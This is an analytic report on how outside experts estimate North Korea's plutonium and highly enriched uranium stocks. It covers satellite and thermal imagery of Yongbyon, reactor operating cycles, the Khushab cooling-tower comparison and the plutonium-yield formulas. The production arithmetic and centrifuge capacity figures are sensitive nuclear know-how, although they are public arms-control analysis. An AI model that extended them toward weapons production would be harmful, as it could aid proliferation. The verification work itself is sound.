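# Estimating fissile material stockpiles from outside: Yongbyon and the comparison with AI computing power

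## What is being estimated, and what outsiders can see

Fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear bomb. North Korea produces both, chiefly at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex north of the capital, Pyongyang. It keeps the amounts secret, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, has had nobody in the country since April 2009. Governments and independent analysts therefore estimate the amounts from outside. They watch the sites by satellite, work out how long and at what rate each plant has run, and convert the result into kilograms. Similar reasoning can be used to estimate other things a rival conceals, including computing power for artificial intelligence, if they leave traces in buildings, power supply and trade.

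Outside estimates of North Korea's stockpiles span a much wider range for uranium than for plutonium. *Countries*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent expert group, gives about 40 kilograms of separated plutonium as of 2024 and 300 to 1,700 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU). *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2025), from VERTIC, a London organization that specializes in checking compliance with arms agreements, puts the HEU stock at up to 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025.

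### The two materials and the size of an arsenal

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. A state that wants a bomb can either concentrate the uranium-235 or turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium.

Plutonium forms in a reactor when an atom of uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and then decays, by way of neptunium, into plutonium. The plutonium stays inside the used fuel, along with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste, until a chemical plant separates it out, a step called reprocessing. Leaving fuel in the reactor longer yields more plutonium per tonne but makes its mix of isotopes worse for weapons. North Korean officials have told visitors that they take the fuel out early, after it has given off 600 to 700 megawatt-days of heat per tonne. VERTIC's *North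 Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure* puts the typical figure for a light water power reactor at about 22,000.

HEU comes from centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall. One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage enriches it further. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 counts as low-enriched (LEU) and serves as reactor fuel. HEU begins at 20 percent, and weapons take about 90 percent. Analysts use separative work units (SWU) to measure both a centrifuge's annual capacity and the work needed to produce a kilogram of enriched uranium.

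The amount of plutonium or HEU needed for a bomb depends on the designers' skill and the kind of weapon they want. In 38 North's *Estimating North Korea’s Nuclear Stockpiles*, a 2021 interview, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who has been inside Yongbyon, gave working figures of five kilograms for a plutonium bomb and 25 for an HEU bomb. He estimated that North Korea then had 25 to 48 kilograms of plutonium and 600 to 950 kilograms of HEU. By his working figures, that would be enough for five to nine plutonium bombs and 24 to 38 uranium bombs, or 29 to 47 in total. Hecker's own range was wider, at 20 to 60 bombs, with 45 the most likely. He thought a competing estimate of 67 to 116, from the RAND Corporation and the Asan Institute, was much too high.

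A count of this sort gives the maximum number of weapons that the material would allow, and Hecker added that North Korea had not necessarily built that many. The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives separate estimates of about 50 warheads in the arsenal and enough material for as many as 90.

### The sites

The uranium starts at Pyongsan, where a mine feeds a mill that turns ore into concentrate. (A second mine, at Wolbisan, also shows signs of activity.) The concentrate goes to Yongbyon, where chemical plants make it into metal fuel rods for a reactor or into gas for centrifuges. Outsiders know little about this middle stage. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) noted that the fuel rods agency inspectors saw in 2009 were too few for the three full loads the reactor had needed since 2013. The agency could not determine where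 the fuel for the latest runs came from.

North Korea's weapons plutonium comes from the 5 MWe reactor, a graphite-moderated, gas-cooled reactor that has run on and off since 1986. The name refers to its electrical output of five megawatts. Its heat output, which determines how much plutonium forms, is several times larger. The design follows Britain's Magnox reactors, which produced both electricity and weapons plutonium from the 1950s. The reactor holds about 50 tonnes of natural uranium metal, and Hecker estimates that it can make at most six kilograms of plutonium a year. It began its seventh operating cycle in October 2024 and was still running in December 2025, according to *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025).

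The used fuel goes a short distance to the Radiochemical Laboratory, the country's only known reprocessing plant. Workers strip the metal cladding from the rods, dissolve the contents in nitric acid and separate out the plutonium. North Korea announced reprocessing campaigns in 2003, 2005 and 2009. The IAEA inferred two more, in 2016 and 2021, from deliveries of chemicals and the operation of a nearby steam plant. It also inferred one in 2025, for which Burkhard and Bridges consider four to six kilograms of plutonium a reasonable estimate.

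Next to the old reactor stands the Experimental Light Water Reactor (ELWR), which burns LEU and has a design output of 100 megawatts of heat. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) dates the start of its commissioning to October 2023. North Korea describes it as a power station. Specialists disagree widely about how much plutonium it could add to the weapons program. Hecker thought that, if run to make plutonium, it could roughly double the output of the 5 MWe reactor, adding about six kilograms a year, whereas Burkhard and Bridges put the figure at as much as 20. North Korea would have to separate this plutonium from a different type of fuel, and nobody outside the country knows whether it has the equipment. For now, the ELWR matters more as a consumer of enriched uranium than as a source of plutonium.

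The original hall of Yongbyon's first enrichment plant dates from 2010. An extension begun in 2013 doubled the floor area, and an annex finished on the outside in 2022 added about a third. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported another extension, begun in mid-September and finished on the outside by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The same complex has a second, separate plant. Satellite images studied by Beyond Parallel (2026), the North Korea project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, show that work on it began in December 2024. In June 2026 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inside an enrichment plant, and the IAEA matched them to the second plant. The agency found that the building had room for up to 28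 cascades on two floors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026).

The other identified enrichment plant is at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) dates Kangson's main hall to 2003. Lewis and Lair's colleagues at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies were the first to identify the plant publicly, but Hecker was still not convinced in 2021 that they had the right place. The IAEA now treats it as an enrichment site, with an annex that seems to have started operating in January 2026.

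The list may be incomplete. The Korea Times adds a third location, Kusong, where it says North Korea is believed to enrich uranium. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four plants were operating, and ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) repeats that count. The IAEA's 2022 and 2024 reports discuss enrichment only at Yongbyon and Kangson. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) allows for the possibility of existing plants that nobody has publicly identified. Undiscovered sites are much less of a concern for plutonium, since Hecker places all production capacity at Yongbyon.

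### Who has been inside, and when

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed the treaty's required inspection agreement until April 1992. The record since then is short and comes mostly from the IAEA.

| Period | Outside access |
|---|---|
| May 1992 to 1994 | IAEA inspectors check North Korea's first declaration, meeting increasing obstruction |
| November 1994 to December 2002 | Inspectors stay at Yongbyon and monitor a freeze on five facilities, agreed with the United States |
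| December 2002 to July 2007 | North Korea sends the inspectors away, announces its withdrawal from the treaty and restarts the 5 MWe reactor |
| July 2007 to April 2009 | Inspectors return to monitor a new shutdown, then leave on 16 April 2009 at North Korea's demand |
| November 2010 | Hecker and two Stanford colleagues see a centrifuge hall and the ELWR under construction |
| Since November 2010 | No access for the IAEA, and no known visit by outside specialists to the enrichment plants |

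Hecker had visited Yongbyon as a private guest before 2010, and much of the published work on plutonium still relies on what he learned there about the reactor.

Access to one site gave no assurance about others. The freeze covered a list of declared facilities, none of them for enrichment. In October 2002 the IAEA wrote to North Korea asking about reports of an enrichment program and got no reply. Lewis and Lair reproduce a satellite image from that year showing Kangson under construction, while inspectors were still living at Yongbyon, roughly a hundred kilometers away.

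Outsiders have also had more access to the plutonium facilities than to the centrifuges. Inspectors obtained design information for the 5 MWe reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory and spent most of a decade beside them. Foreign specialists have visited the centrifuges once.

### The account that every estimate fills in

Hecker derived his plutonium figure from production, losses and test use. The same account works for both materials:

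**stock = material produced − process losses − material used in tests**

Production is the largest term and takes the most work. For plutonium it is a product of three quantities:

**plutonium produced = thermal power × operating time × plutonium formed per unit of heat**

For HEU the quantities are different:

**HEU produced = (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year × years) ÷ SWU needed per kilogram**

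Lewis and Lair apply the uranium formula to the main hall at Kangson. They assume 3,936 machines at 4 SWU each, or 15,744 SWU a year, and convert that into 73 kilograms of HEU. An error in any factor carries over into the estimate. If the hall held half as many machines, it would make half as much HEU, and the mistake might not be visible from above.

The formula also assumes that every machine always works toward weapons material, but some do so only part of the time or not at all. North Korean officials told Hecker that the ELWR needs four tonnes of LEU fuel, and he estimated that the Yongbyon plant, at the size it had reached by 2013, could make that much in a year. If the plant spent a year making reactor fuel, it would add nothing to the HEU stock that year, but it would look much the same from orbit.

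Losses occur mainly in reprocessing, where some plutonium stays behind in the cladding and the liquid waste. VERTIC models these losses at 15 percent. Material used in tests matters far more for the plutonium estimate than for the uranium estimate. North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, the last in 2017, without making clear which material each device contained. If all six had used five kilograms of plutonium each, they would have consumed 30 kilograms, which is large compared with a stock of about 40 kilograms. Six uranium devices at 25 kilograms each would have consumed 150 kilograms, which is well within the uncertainty about the HEU stock.

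### The evidence and the people who use it

These calculations draw on imagery, visits, declarations and physical samples, with imagery supplying the most evidence. Satellites take visible-light, infrared and radar pictures that show new buildings, vehicles, steam and warm water leaving a reactor. In September 2024, state media also began publishing photographs taken on the ground, of Kim touring the enrichment halls. VERTIC describes the information in them as unprecedented in open sources. North Korea chose what to show, and other halls may look different.

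Visitors can see what a roof hides, such as the number of machines in a room, but visits are rare and the hosts run them. Declarations are a state's own account of the nuclear material it has made and holds. In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea reported less than 100 grams of plutonium and claimed to have reprocessed fuel only once. Inspectors can check such claims against physical samples. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, recounts how, within months, laboratory analysis contradicted the declaration by pointing to several reprocessing campaigns. Inspectors need access to take samples inside a plant, so this evidence stopped when they left.

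The IAEA reports to its member states every year and updates them in between. It describes activity building by building, but its 2022 and 2024 reports give no total in kilograms for either material. In both, the agency also warns that without access it cannot confirm whether a facility is operating or what it is for. The published totals come from other organizations. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, where Burkhard works, publishes both imagery studies and stock estimates. 38 North, a website devoted to North Korea, and CSIS concentrate on imagery and commentary. Academic groups do more specialized work, such as computer models of the reactor core and the Stanford team's probabilistic estimate of enrichment capacity, which starts from the centrifuge materials that North Korea could buy or make. VERTIC's *North Korea’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Capabilities*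 outlines a joint project in which the Middlebury institute gathers the open sources, VERTIC models production, and the Royal United Services Institute in London works out what inspectors ought to check first.

These groups share more of their inputs than the number of separate publications suggests. VERTIC's plutonium model relies partly on operating cycles that the IAEA identified and on what North Korean officials told visitors about the fuel. Lewis and Lair's calculation uses 4 SWU per machine, a figure claimed by North Korean scientists that the two analysts checked against customs data and the machines' appearance. Hecker's party heard an equivalent figure in 2010, when it was told that 2,000 centrifuges had a combined capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. Two estimates may agree because both depend on what a North Korean engineer said during that visit.

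## Establishing when the reactor ran and at what power

The plutonium calculation starts with the 5 MWe reactor's operating time and thermal power. Analysts can date its runs fairly well from satellite images. Its power is much harder to observe, and most estimates use an assumed value.

Analysts infer when the reactor ran, and at what power, from the heat it gives off. Carbon dioxide gas flowing through the core carries heat from the fuel to boilers, which make steam for a turbine. At full power, the turbine turns roughly a fifth of the heat into electricity. Cooling water carries off most of the rest, about 20 megawatts, and releases it outdoors.

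### Signs of operation

Until 2008 the reactor's heat left through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporated and rose as a plume. A plume was strong evidence that the reactor was running, because cold water would not have produced one. The absence of a plume was weaker evidence that it was shut down, because vapor can disperse in warm, dry air without forming a visible cloud. North Korea blew up the tower in June 2008 to show good faith during the six-party talks on its nuclear program (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, *Verifying North Korea’s Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, 2021). The reactor restarted in 2013 and has since released its cooling water into the Kuryong River, which runs past the site.

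Analysts now rely on that discharge more than any other sign. A visible stream at the outlet shows that pumps are running, but the water may be cold. At the neighboring ELWR, the IAEA saw a strong outflow from the cooling system from mid-October 2023, which it took as a sign that North Korea was commissioning the reactor. In December, after finding that the water was warm, the IAEA (2023) concluded that the reactor had probably reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Water may therefore have been flowing for up to two months while the reactor produced no nuclear heat. Water can also keep flowing after a shutdown, because used fuel still gives off heat as its radioactive products decay.

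In winter, ice helps distinguish warm water from cold. Liu and Bermudez report in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* that in January 2017, when most of the river had frozen, open water ran downstream from the outlet. They judged that the reactor was very likely operating again. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* (2022) describes a semicircle of thawed water around the outlet in late January and early February 2022, with temperature differences of up to 3 °C where the discharge entered the river.

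Ice can serve as evidence for only part of the year, and since late 2023 the ELWR has been a second source of warm water nearby. Melted snow on a roof is less reliable evidence. In early 2022 Beyond Parallel saw it on the Radiochemical Laboratory and the centrifuge plant, but attributed it to dark roofs, shelter from the northwest wind and people working inside.

Steam from the turbine hall is more direct evidence that the reactor is running, because making steam takes a lot of heat. Burkhard and Bridges found steam there on 5 December 2025, along with hot water at the outlet. But steam is easiest to see in cold air, and analysts often see none when other signs suggest that the reactor is running.

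Deliveries of carbon dioxide are another sign that the reactor is running, because it leaks some of this coolant and the operators have to replace it. But they would also need gas before a restart, and a truck may come and go between two satellite passes.

### Thermal images

Analysts calculate the surface temperatures of the ground and buildings from infrared radiation that Landsat and similar American satellites record. 38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) gives the resolution of these images as about 100 meters and the interval between them as roughly two weeks. A single pixel can therefore cover the reactor building, the yard and neighboring buildings, and it shows only their average temperature. The method works best for buildings that stay hot for weeks.

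Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* (2024) tested the reliability of thermal images by comparing 29 sets, taken between January 2022 and March 2024, with other reports on the two reactors. In eight of those months the images showed strong heat over one or both reactors or in the river, and no other source reported that the reactors were off at those times. In seven other months the heat was weak although at least one reactor was running. On 7 February 2023 the images showed no distinct heat over the 5 MWe reactor, although an ordinary satellite photograph had shown water leaving its discharge pipe three days earlier.

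A strong signal is therefore good evidence that the reactor was operating, but a weak one is little evidence either way. Even the reliability of strong signals has been only lightly tested, because the study describes just three interruptions at the 5 MWe reactor, which left few chances to see a strong signal while it was off. Heat can also come from other sources nearby. A foundry next to the reactor sometimes gives off the strongest heat in the image, and in winter the sun can warm rocks and sand in shallow parts of the river. Beyond Parallel thought the sun's warming probably explained a warm patch just south of the reactors on 11 January 2022. Its images from later that winter are stronger evidence of operation because the ice at the outlet had also melted.

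Sharper thermal images can distinguish individual buildings. 38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) used such images and found that the ELWR's dome gave off less heat than the much smaller 5 MWe reactor. It inferred that the ELWR, if operating, was probably running below its design power. This comparison works only if heat escapes about equally well through the outer surfaces of both buildings, and differences in insulation could change that.

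### Has North Korea hidden the reactor's heat?

In late 2025 the remote-sensing specialist Bruce Songhak Chung argued in Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet that covers North Korea, that the country had insulated the 5 MWe reactor in this way, adding thermal cladding to the walls and roof that summer. Landsat images had shown the building warmer than its surroundings in April. By November it was cooler, although the reactor was running. Chung reported more readings in Daily NK in 2026.

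| Date | Reactor building | Surrounding area | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | 22 to 23 °C | 19 °C on average | Not reported |
| 3 November 2025 | 3 to 4 °C | Warmer than the building on average | 8 °C near the shore, where cooling water enters |
| 21 December 2025 | −6 to −5 °C | −7 to −2 °C | −1 to 0 °C |
| 22 January 2026 | −15 to −14 °C | −11 °C on average, −17 °C at the lowest | Not reported |

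Other evidence supports two parts of this account. The reactor was certainly operating, since Burkhard and Bridges saw steam and hot discharge there in December. The renovation is also well documented. 38 North, which Chung cites, found that workers had resealed or replaced the roof and painted the walls between April and August 2025.

The insulation is inferred from the temperatures, and other explanations are possible. Pale paint absorbs less sunlight, which would make the building cooler in daytime images, and some metal roofs give off so little infrared that they look colder than they are. The published comparison has only one image from before the work, taken in a different season. Landsat images had already failed to show the running reactor in February 2023, under the old roof.

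In freezing weather, a river stays near 0 °C and any unheated roof will be colder than that. This would explain why the building was colder than the river in December, which Chung treats as abnormal. On both winter dates, the building was within the range of temperatures for the area. The readings suggest that very little heat was reaching its surface, which insulation alone could explain. In the first article, Chung described the cladding as apparently an attempt to hinder satellite analysis. In the second, Chung left open whether North Korea wanted to hide the heat or just save energy.

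In either case, the work has made one method less useful without hiding the reactor. Insulation can stop heat from leaking through the walls, but the cooling water still has to carry 20 megawatts of heat off the site. On the November day when the building looked cold, a photograph showed foam where the discharge entered the river, and the thermal image showed warmer water beside the shore.

### Gaps between images

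The reactor stops and starts more often than a few satellite images can show. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021), images showed water discharge from 25 August 2021 until at least 9 September, none on 1 October, and discharge again on 2 October. An analyst with only the 1 October image might have recorded a shutdown, and one with only the 2 October image would have had no reason to suspect an interruption. 38 North had seen no steam or carbon dioxide deliveries that might have settled the question, and concluded only that the reactor might still be operating.

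The IAEA counted eleven short shutdowns of the reactor in the year to August 2024, each lasting a few days, and a longer one of up to 26 days in September and October 2023. Someone who received one satellite image every two weeks would have about a one-in-five chance of catching a three-day shutdown. They could expect to notice two or three of the eleven short ones, or fewer if clouds blocked some images.

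Missing the short stops adds limited error to an estimate for the whole year. If each lasted two to five days, the reactor was off for 48 to 81 days in total, so it ran for 78 to 87 percent of the year.

Analysts make a larger error when they mistake a pause for the end of a cycle, since the discharge of cooling water stops in both cases. According to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), the group reported in May 2024 that the discharge had stopped and took this as a likely refueling. The IAEA dates the refueling shutdown to August. An analyst who accepted the May date would have underestimated the cycle's length by about three months. Later activity at the reprocessing plant can help show whether fuel was removed.

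### The operating periods

Despite these difficulties, analysts broadly agree on when the reactor has run. The dates in the table come from de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt for the first five cycles, and from the IAEA, as reported by VERTIC and by Burkhard and Bridges, for the last two.

| Cycle | Period | Length | Disagreements and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1986 to 1994 | About 8 years | How much fuel North Korea removed during a shutdown in 1989 |
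| 2 | February 2003 to April 2005 | 26 months | de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt also give January 2003 as the start |
| 3 | June 2005 to July 2007 | 25 months | None in these sources |
| 4 | August 2013 to October 2015 | 26 months | 38 North judged that in 2015 the reactor ran on and off at low power, or not at all |
| 5 | Early 2016 to spring 2018 | About 26 months | 38 North judged it idle or at low power from January to August 2016; Liu and Bermudez reported a restart in January 2017 |
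| 6 | July 2021 to August 2024 | 37 months | 38 North took a stop reported in May 2024 as a likely refueling |
| 7 | Mid-October 2024, continuing | 22 months by August 2026 | 38 North gives the preceding break as three months; the IAEA's dates make it about two |

Between the fifth and sixth cycles, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt found no indication that the reactor ran in 2019 or 2020.

The disagreement over 2015 and 2016 is the most serious since inspectors left. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt treat the fourth and fifth cycles as 52 months of fairly steady running. If the reactor did little in 2015 and did not restart until January 2017, about 22 of those months produced little or no plutonium. Thermal images alone would not justify removing so many months, because Landsat has often missed a running reactor. But 38 North's analysts had already reached the same view from ordinary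 high-resolution images and used the thermal images as a check.

The seventh cycle was probably still under way in August 2026. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* reports discharge in images from January to April 2026. After the IAEA issued its annual report in late August, the agency's head said the cycle was likely continuing, according to *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). In September the EU also referred to the reactor's continued operation in a statement to the agency's board.

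It is uncertain how much longer the cycle will last. North Korean officials have told visitors that they replace the fuel every two to three years, which would put the next refueling between October 2026 and October 2027. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, told Radio Free Asia that the reactor runs for "about a year or so" before North Korea unloads it, but every completed cycle in the table lasted longer than that.

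VERTIC handled conflicting reports more formally. For its computer model of plutonium production, it collected claims about the reactor from open sources and scored each by how likely it made operation appear. Under such a scheme, Liu and Bermudez's "very likely operating" in 2017 should score higher than 38 North's statement in 2021 that the reactor might still be running. VERTIC plotted the scores by date alongside the operating periods used in the model, so readers can see which claims support each period and where they conflict.

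However, the scores measure how confident the original analysts sounded, and those analysts may have been wrong. Several claims may also rest on the same satellite image or IAEA statement. When VERTIC turns the scores into periods of operation, it has to count a month in which the reactor probably ran at low power as either operating or not.

### Why the river does not reveal the power

The IAEA estimated that the ELWR ran for about 70 percent of the time between August 2024 and August 2025. Burkhard and Bridges still could not determine how much plutonium the reactor had made, because they did not know what power it ran at.

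In principle, the cooling water should give the answer. Powers (1995), in *Cooling tower and plume modeling for satellite remote sensing applications*, a report for the US Department of Energy, started from the idea that the heat a plant throws away indirectly indicates how much power it generates. For a reactor that discharges into a river, the sum is short. Warming one cubic meter of water by 1 °C takes about 4.19 megajoules, so:

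**waste heat in megawatts = 4.19 × flow in cubic meters per second × temperature rise in °C**

A reactor can release the same amount of waste heat in a small flow of hot water or a larger flow of lukewarm water. If the 5 MWe reactor gives off 20 megawatts of waste heat and its cooling water warms by 10 °C, the flow must be about 0.48 cubic meters a second. If the water warms by only 5 °C, the flow must be about 0.96 cubic meters a second.

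The flow of cooling water alone is a poor guide to a reactor's power. *What is the Size of Khushab II?* (Cochran 2006) gives figures for the plutonium reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. At 2,150 MWt, each needed 11.3 cubic meters of cooling water a second, which the formula converts to a temperature rise of about 45 °C. Each reactor produced more than a hundred times as much waste heat as the one at Yongbyon, but used only about 24 times as much water as in the first example.

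When Liu and Bermudez saw the ice-free plume in January 2017, they wrote that it was impossible to estimate the reactor's power because they could measure neither the flow nor the temperature rise. They said only that the power "may be considerable." An image shows the width of the stream but not its depth or speed. Landsat can measure the river's surface temperature, but its pixels are far wider than the outlet and mix the discharge with colder water. To calculate the temperature rise, analysts would also need the temperature of the water entering the plant. They cannot infer the power from the size of the hole in the ice alone, because it also depends on the weather, the current and the thickness of the ice.

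Rough measurements would not help much either. If an analyst could establish that the flow was between 0.3 and 0.6 cubic meters a second and the temperature rise between 5 and 10 °C, the waste heat could be anywhere from 6 to 25 megawatts. The reactor could then be running at less than a third of its full power, at full power, or anywhere in between.

### Khushab: measuring the cooling towers

At Khushab in Pakistan, where four reactors produce plutonium for weapons, analysts had something they could measure. The reactors lose their heat through mechanical-draft cooling towers, rows of cells in which fans move air past the warm water. How much heat the towers can remove depends largely on their area, which is visible from above. (Analysts who estimate the size of data centers also look at cooling equipment.)

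The method gave a reasonable figure for the first reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab* estimated that the towers could remove 50 to 100 megawatts and put the reactor at about 50 MWt. Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, measured the row of towers at about 58 by 10 meters. Russian engineering data suggested that towers of this type could remove 0.093 to 0.116 megawatts per square meter, or 54 to 67 megawatts in total. Cochran thought the true figure might be lower in Khushab's hot climate, which would fit a reactor of about 40 MWt. The Institute also tried a Landsat thermal image from July 1999, but it did not show clearly whether the reactor was running.

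The second reactor caused a much larger disagreement in 2006, when it was still under construction and had no cooling towers. In a satellite image, the Institute's analysts saw a dark ring about five meters across inside the building and took it for the reactor vessel. The Savannah River reactors had vessels of about that width, so the analysts concluded that Pakistan was building a reactor of more than 1,000 MWt. The US State Department said that it would be less than a tenth as powerful.

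Cochran sided with the government and argued that the ring was probably shielding, with a smaller vessel to go inside it. He pointed to the Indian reactor CIRUS, which produced 40 MWt and had a vessel 2.8 meters wide surrounded by iron rings up to 5.4 meters across. The Institute replied that this was an old design and that builders put the vessel in place before its shielding. Cochran answered that the makers of similar reactors had built the vessels in workshops and lowered them in later. He estimated the power at 40 to 100 MWt and proposed checking it against the cooling equipment Pakistan built. Cooling cells of about 70 square meters each, numbering 8 to 16, would be strong evidence for 50 to 100 MWt. A 1,000 MWt reactor would need something on the scale of two of the 30-meter towers that serve a large American power station.

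Brannan (2010), in *Steam Emitted From Second Khushab Reactor Cooling Towers*, noticed what looked like steam blurring the cooling towers' fan blades in an image from 31 December 2009, and concluded that the reactor had at least begun initial operation. Patton (2012), in *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, estimated from the towers' horizontal area that each of the three completed reactors had a power of 40 to 90 MWt. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan begins operating third Khushab plutonium production reactor* (2014) gives 40 to 50 MWt for each. Both ranges are far below the Institute's 2006 estimate and fit the range Cochran had proposed.

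The method was meant to set an upper bound on the reactor's power, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute where Patton was a guest researcher. A reactor cannot run for long at more power than its cooling system can handle, but its builders may install more cooling than it needs. That possibility led to a later argument about whether the newer reactors, which have more cooling towers, could make twice as much plutonium as the first. In Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015), the analyst Mansoor Ahmed dismissed the idea that extra towers meant extra power as speculation from photographs. The size of a tower also doesn't show how hard the operators run the reactor. The International Panel on Fissile Materials used 50 percent of capacity to estimate yearly plutonium production.

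### The power assumed for Yongbyon

Yongbyon's 5 MWe reactor has had no cooling tower to measure since 2008, so analysts estimate its power from its design and their judgment of its performance. For the runs since 2003, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume a thermal power of 20 to 25 MWt. They multiply this by a capacity factor, which is the reactor's actual output over a period as a share of its output at constant full power. Their low case is 20 MWt at 70 percent and their high case is 25 MWt at 80 percent, which give average outputs of 14 MWt and 20 MWt. For the same operating dates, the high case therefore produces 43 percent more heat than the low one.

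The IAEA's count of shutdowns in 2023 and 2024 suggests that the reactor ran often enough for either case, but it does not show whether the reactor was at full power on the days it ran. A single range may not fit every cycle. VERTIC notes that the graphite in reactors of this type can warp, which would probably reduce performance with age, and this reactor is now 40 years old.

North Korean officials have cited a fuel burnup of 600 to 700 megawatt-days per tonne. To reach that level in two to three years, the 50-tonne core would need an average output of 27 to 48 MWt, more than analysts think the reactor can produce at full power. At 14 to 20 MWt, a 26-month cycle would bring the fuel to only about 220 to 320 megawatt-days per tonne.

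## Calculating the plutonium made in the fuel

With a thermal power and a set of operating dates, analysts can calculate the plutonium by multiplication. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, gave a formula that other studies of Yongbyon still use as a benchmark:

**plutonium in grams = thermal power in MWt × days × capacity factor × 0.9**

Multiplying the reactor's power by the number of days and the capacity factor gives the heat it produced, in megawatt-days (MWd). The 0.9 is the yield, the grams of plutonium the fuel gains per megawatt-day.

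### Where the 0.9 comes from

One megawatt-day of heat takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions, which would use up roughly 1.05 grams of uranium-235. Each fission releases two or three neutrons. One has to cause the next fission, and uranium-238 absorbs many of the others and begins turning into plutonium. The graphite, cladding and control rods absorb some too. A yield of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day corresponds to about 84 new plutonium atoms for every 100 fissions.

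The yield falls as burnup rises, because the plutonium in the fuel also absorbs neutrons. Some of its atoms split, which adds heat while removing plutonium. Others become plutonium-240, which makes the material less suitable for weapons. Albright put the yield at about 0.6 grams for fuel taken to 4,000 MWd/t. He used 0.9 grams only for weapons-grade plutonium, which this kind of reactor produces at burnups below about 800 to 1,000 MWd/t, and allowed for a variation of up to 10 percent.

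In *An Estimation of Plutonium Inventories of 5MWe Yongbyon Reactor with MCNP6*, Park and Hong (2019) tested the fixed figure with two computer programs. MCNP6 follows simulated neutrons through a model of the core with 2,140 fuel zones, while ORIGEN-S treats all the fuel as a single point with average properties. In MCNP6 the yield peaked at 0.885 grams at 100 MWd/t and fell to about 0.81 by 667 MWd/t. In ORIGEN-S it peaked at 1.06 and fell to about 0.93 over a similar range. Albright's 0.9 lies between the two programs' results and is within about 15 percent of both at the burnups that matter for Yongbyon.

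The programs' results differed more on the plutonium's quality. A common definition of weapons-grade plutonium is at least 93 percent plutonium-239, and the plutonium in the fuel fell below that level at 835 MWd/t in ORIGEN-S but not until 1,247 MWd/t in MCNP6. By either calculation, North Korea could run the reactor for years before the plutonium fell below weapons grade.

### One year of operation

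At 25 MWt and a capacity factor of 80 percent, a year's production is 25 × 365 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 6,570 grams. Albright rounded this to 6.6 kilograms and thought that 80 percent was probably the most the reactor could manage. Other values give these results, in kilograms a year:

| Thermal power | 60 percent | 70 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MWt | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 25 MWt | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
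| 30 MWt | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

The table covers the range of power estimates that Albright found in 1994. A capacity factor of 60 percent is close to the historical average for commercial gas-graphite reactors. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) provides some direct support for the middle row. It reports that the control-room dials read 25 MWt when a Stanford delegation visited in January 2004.

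Because the formula only multiplies its inputs, a 10 percent error in any one of them changes the answer by 10 percent. The most important input is therefore the one analysts know least well, which over long periods has been the capacity factor. Eight years at 25 MWt and an 80 percent capacity factor would have produced 53 kilograms of plutonium. Albright's best estimate for the fuel that North Korea unloaded in 1994, after eight years of operation, was 25 kilograms. If that was the reactor's first load, its average capacity factor was about 38 percent. American officials told Albright that the reactor had run badly in its early years.

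Hecker told 38 North that the reactor could make at most six kilograms of plutonium a year in "full operation". This figure is better understood as the output of a very good year. It cannot assume constant full power, because the formula gives 8.2 kilograms for a year of running nonstop at 25 MWt. Making six kilograms requires a capacity factor of 73 percent at 25 MWt, or 91 percent at 20 MWt.

### The whole history, from burnup

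Analysts can also start from the fuel:

**plutonium in grams = tonnes of fuel × burnup in MWd/t × 0.9**

Multiplying fuel mass by burnup also gives the heat produced, so the physics is the same. This version is useful when the operating record is poor but there is other evidence of burnup, such as the isotopes in a plutonium sample.

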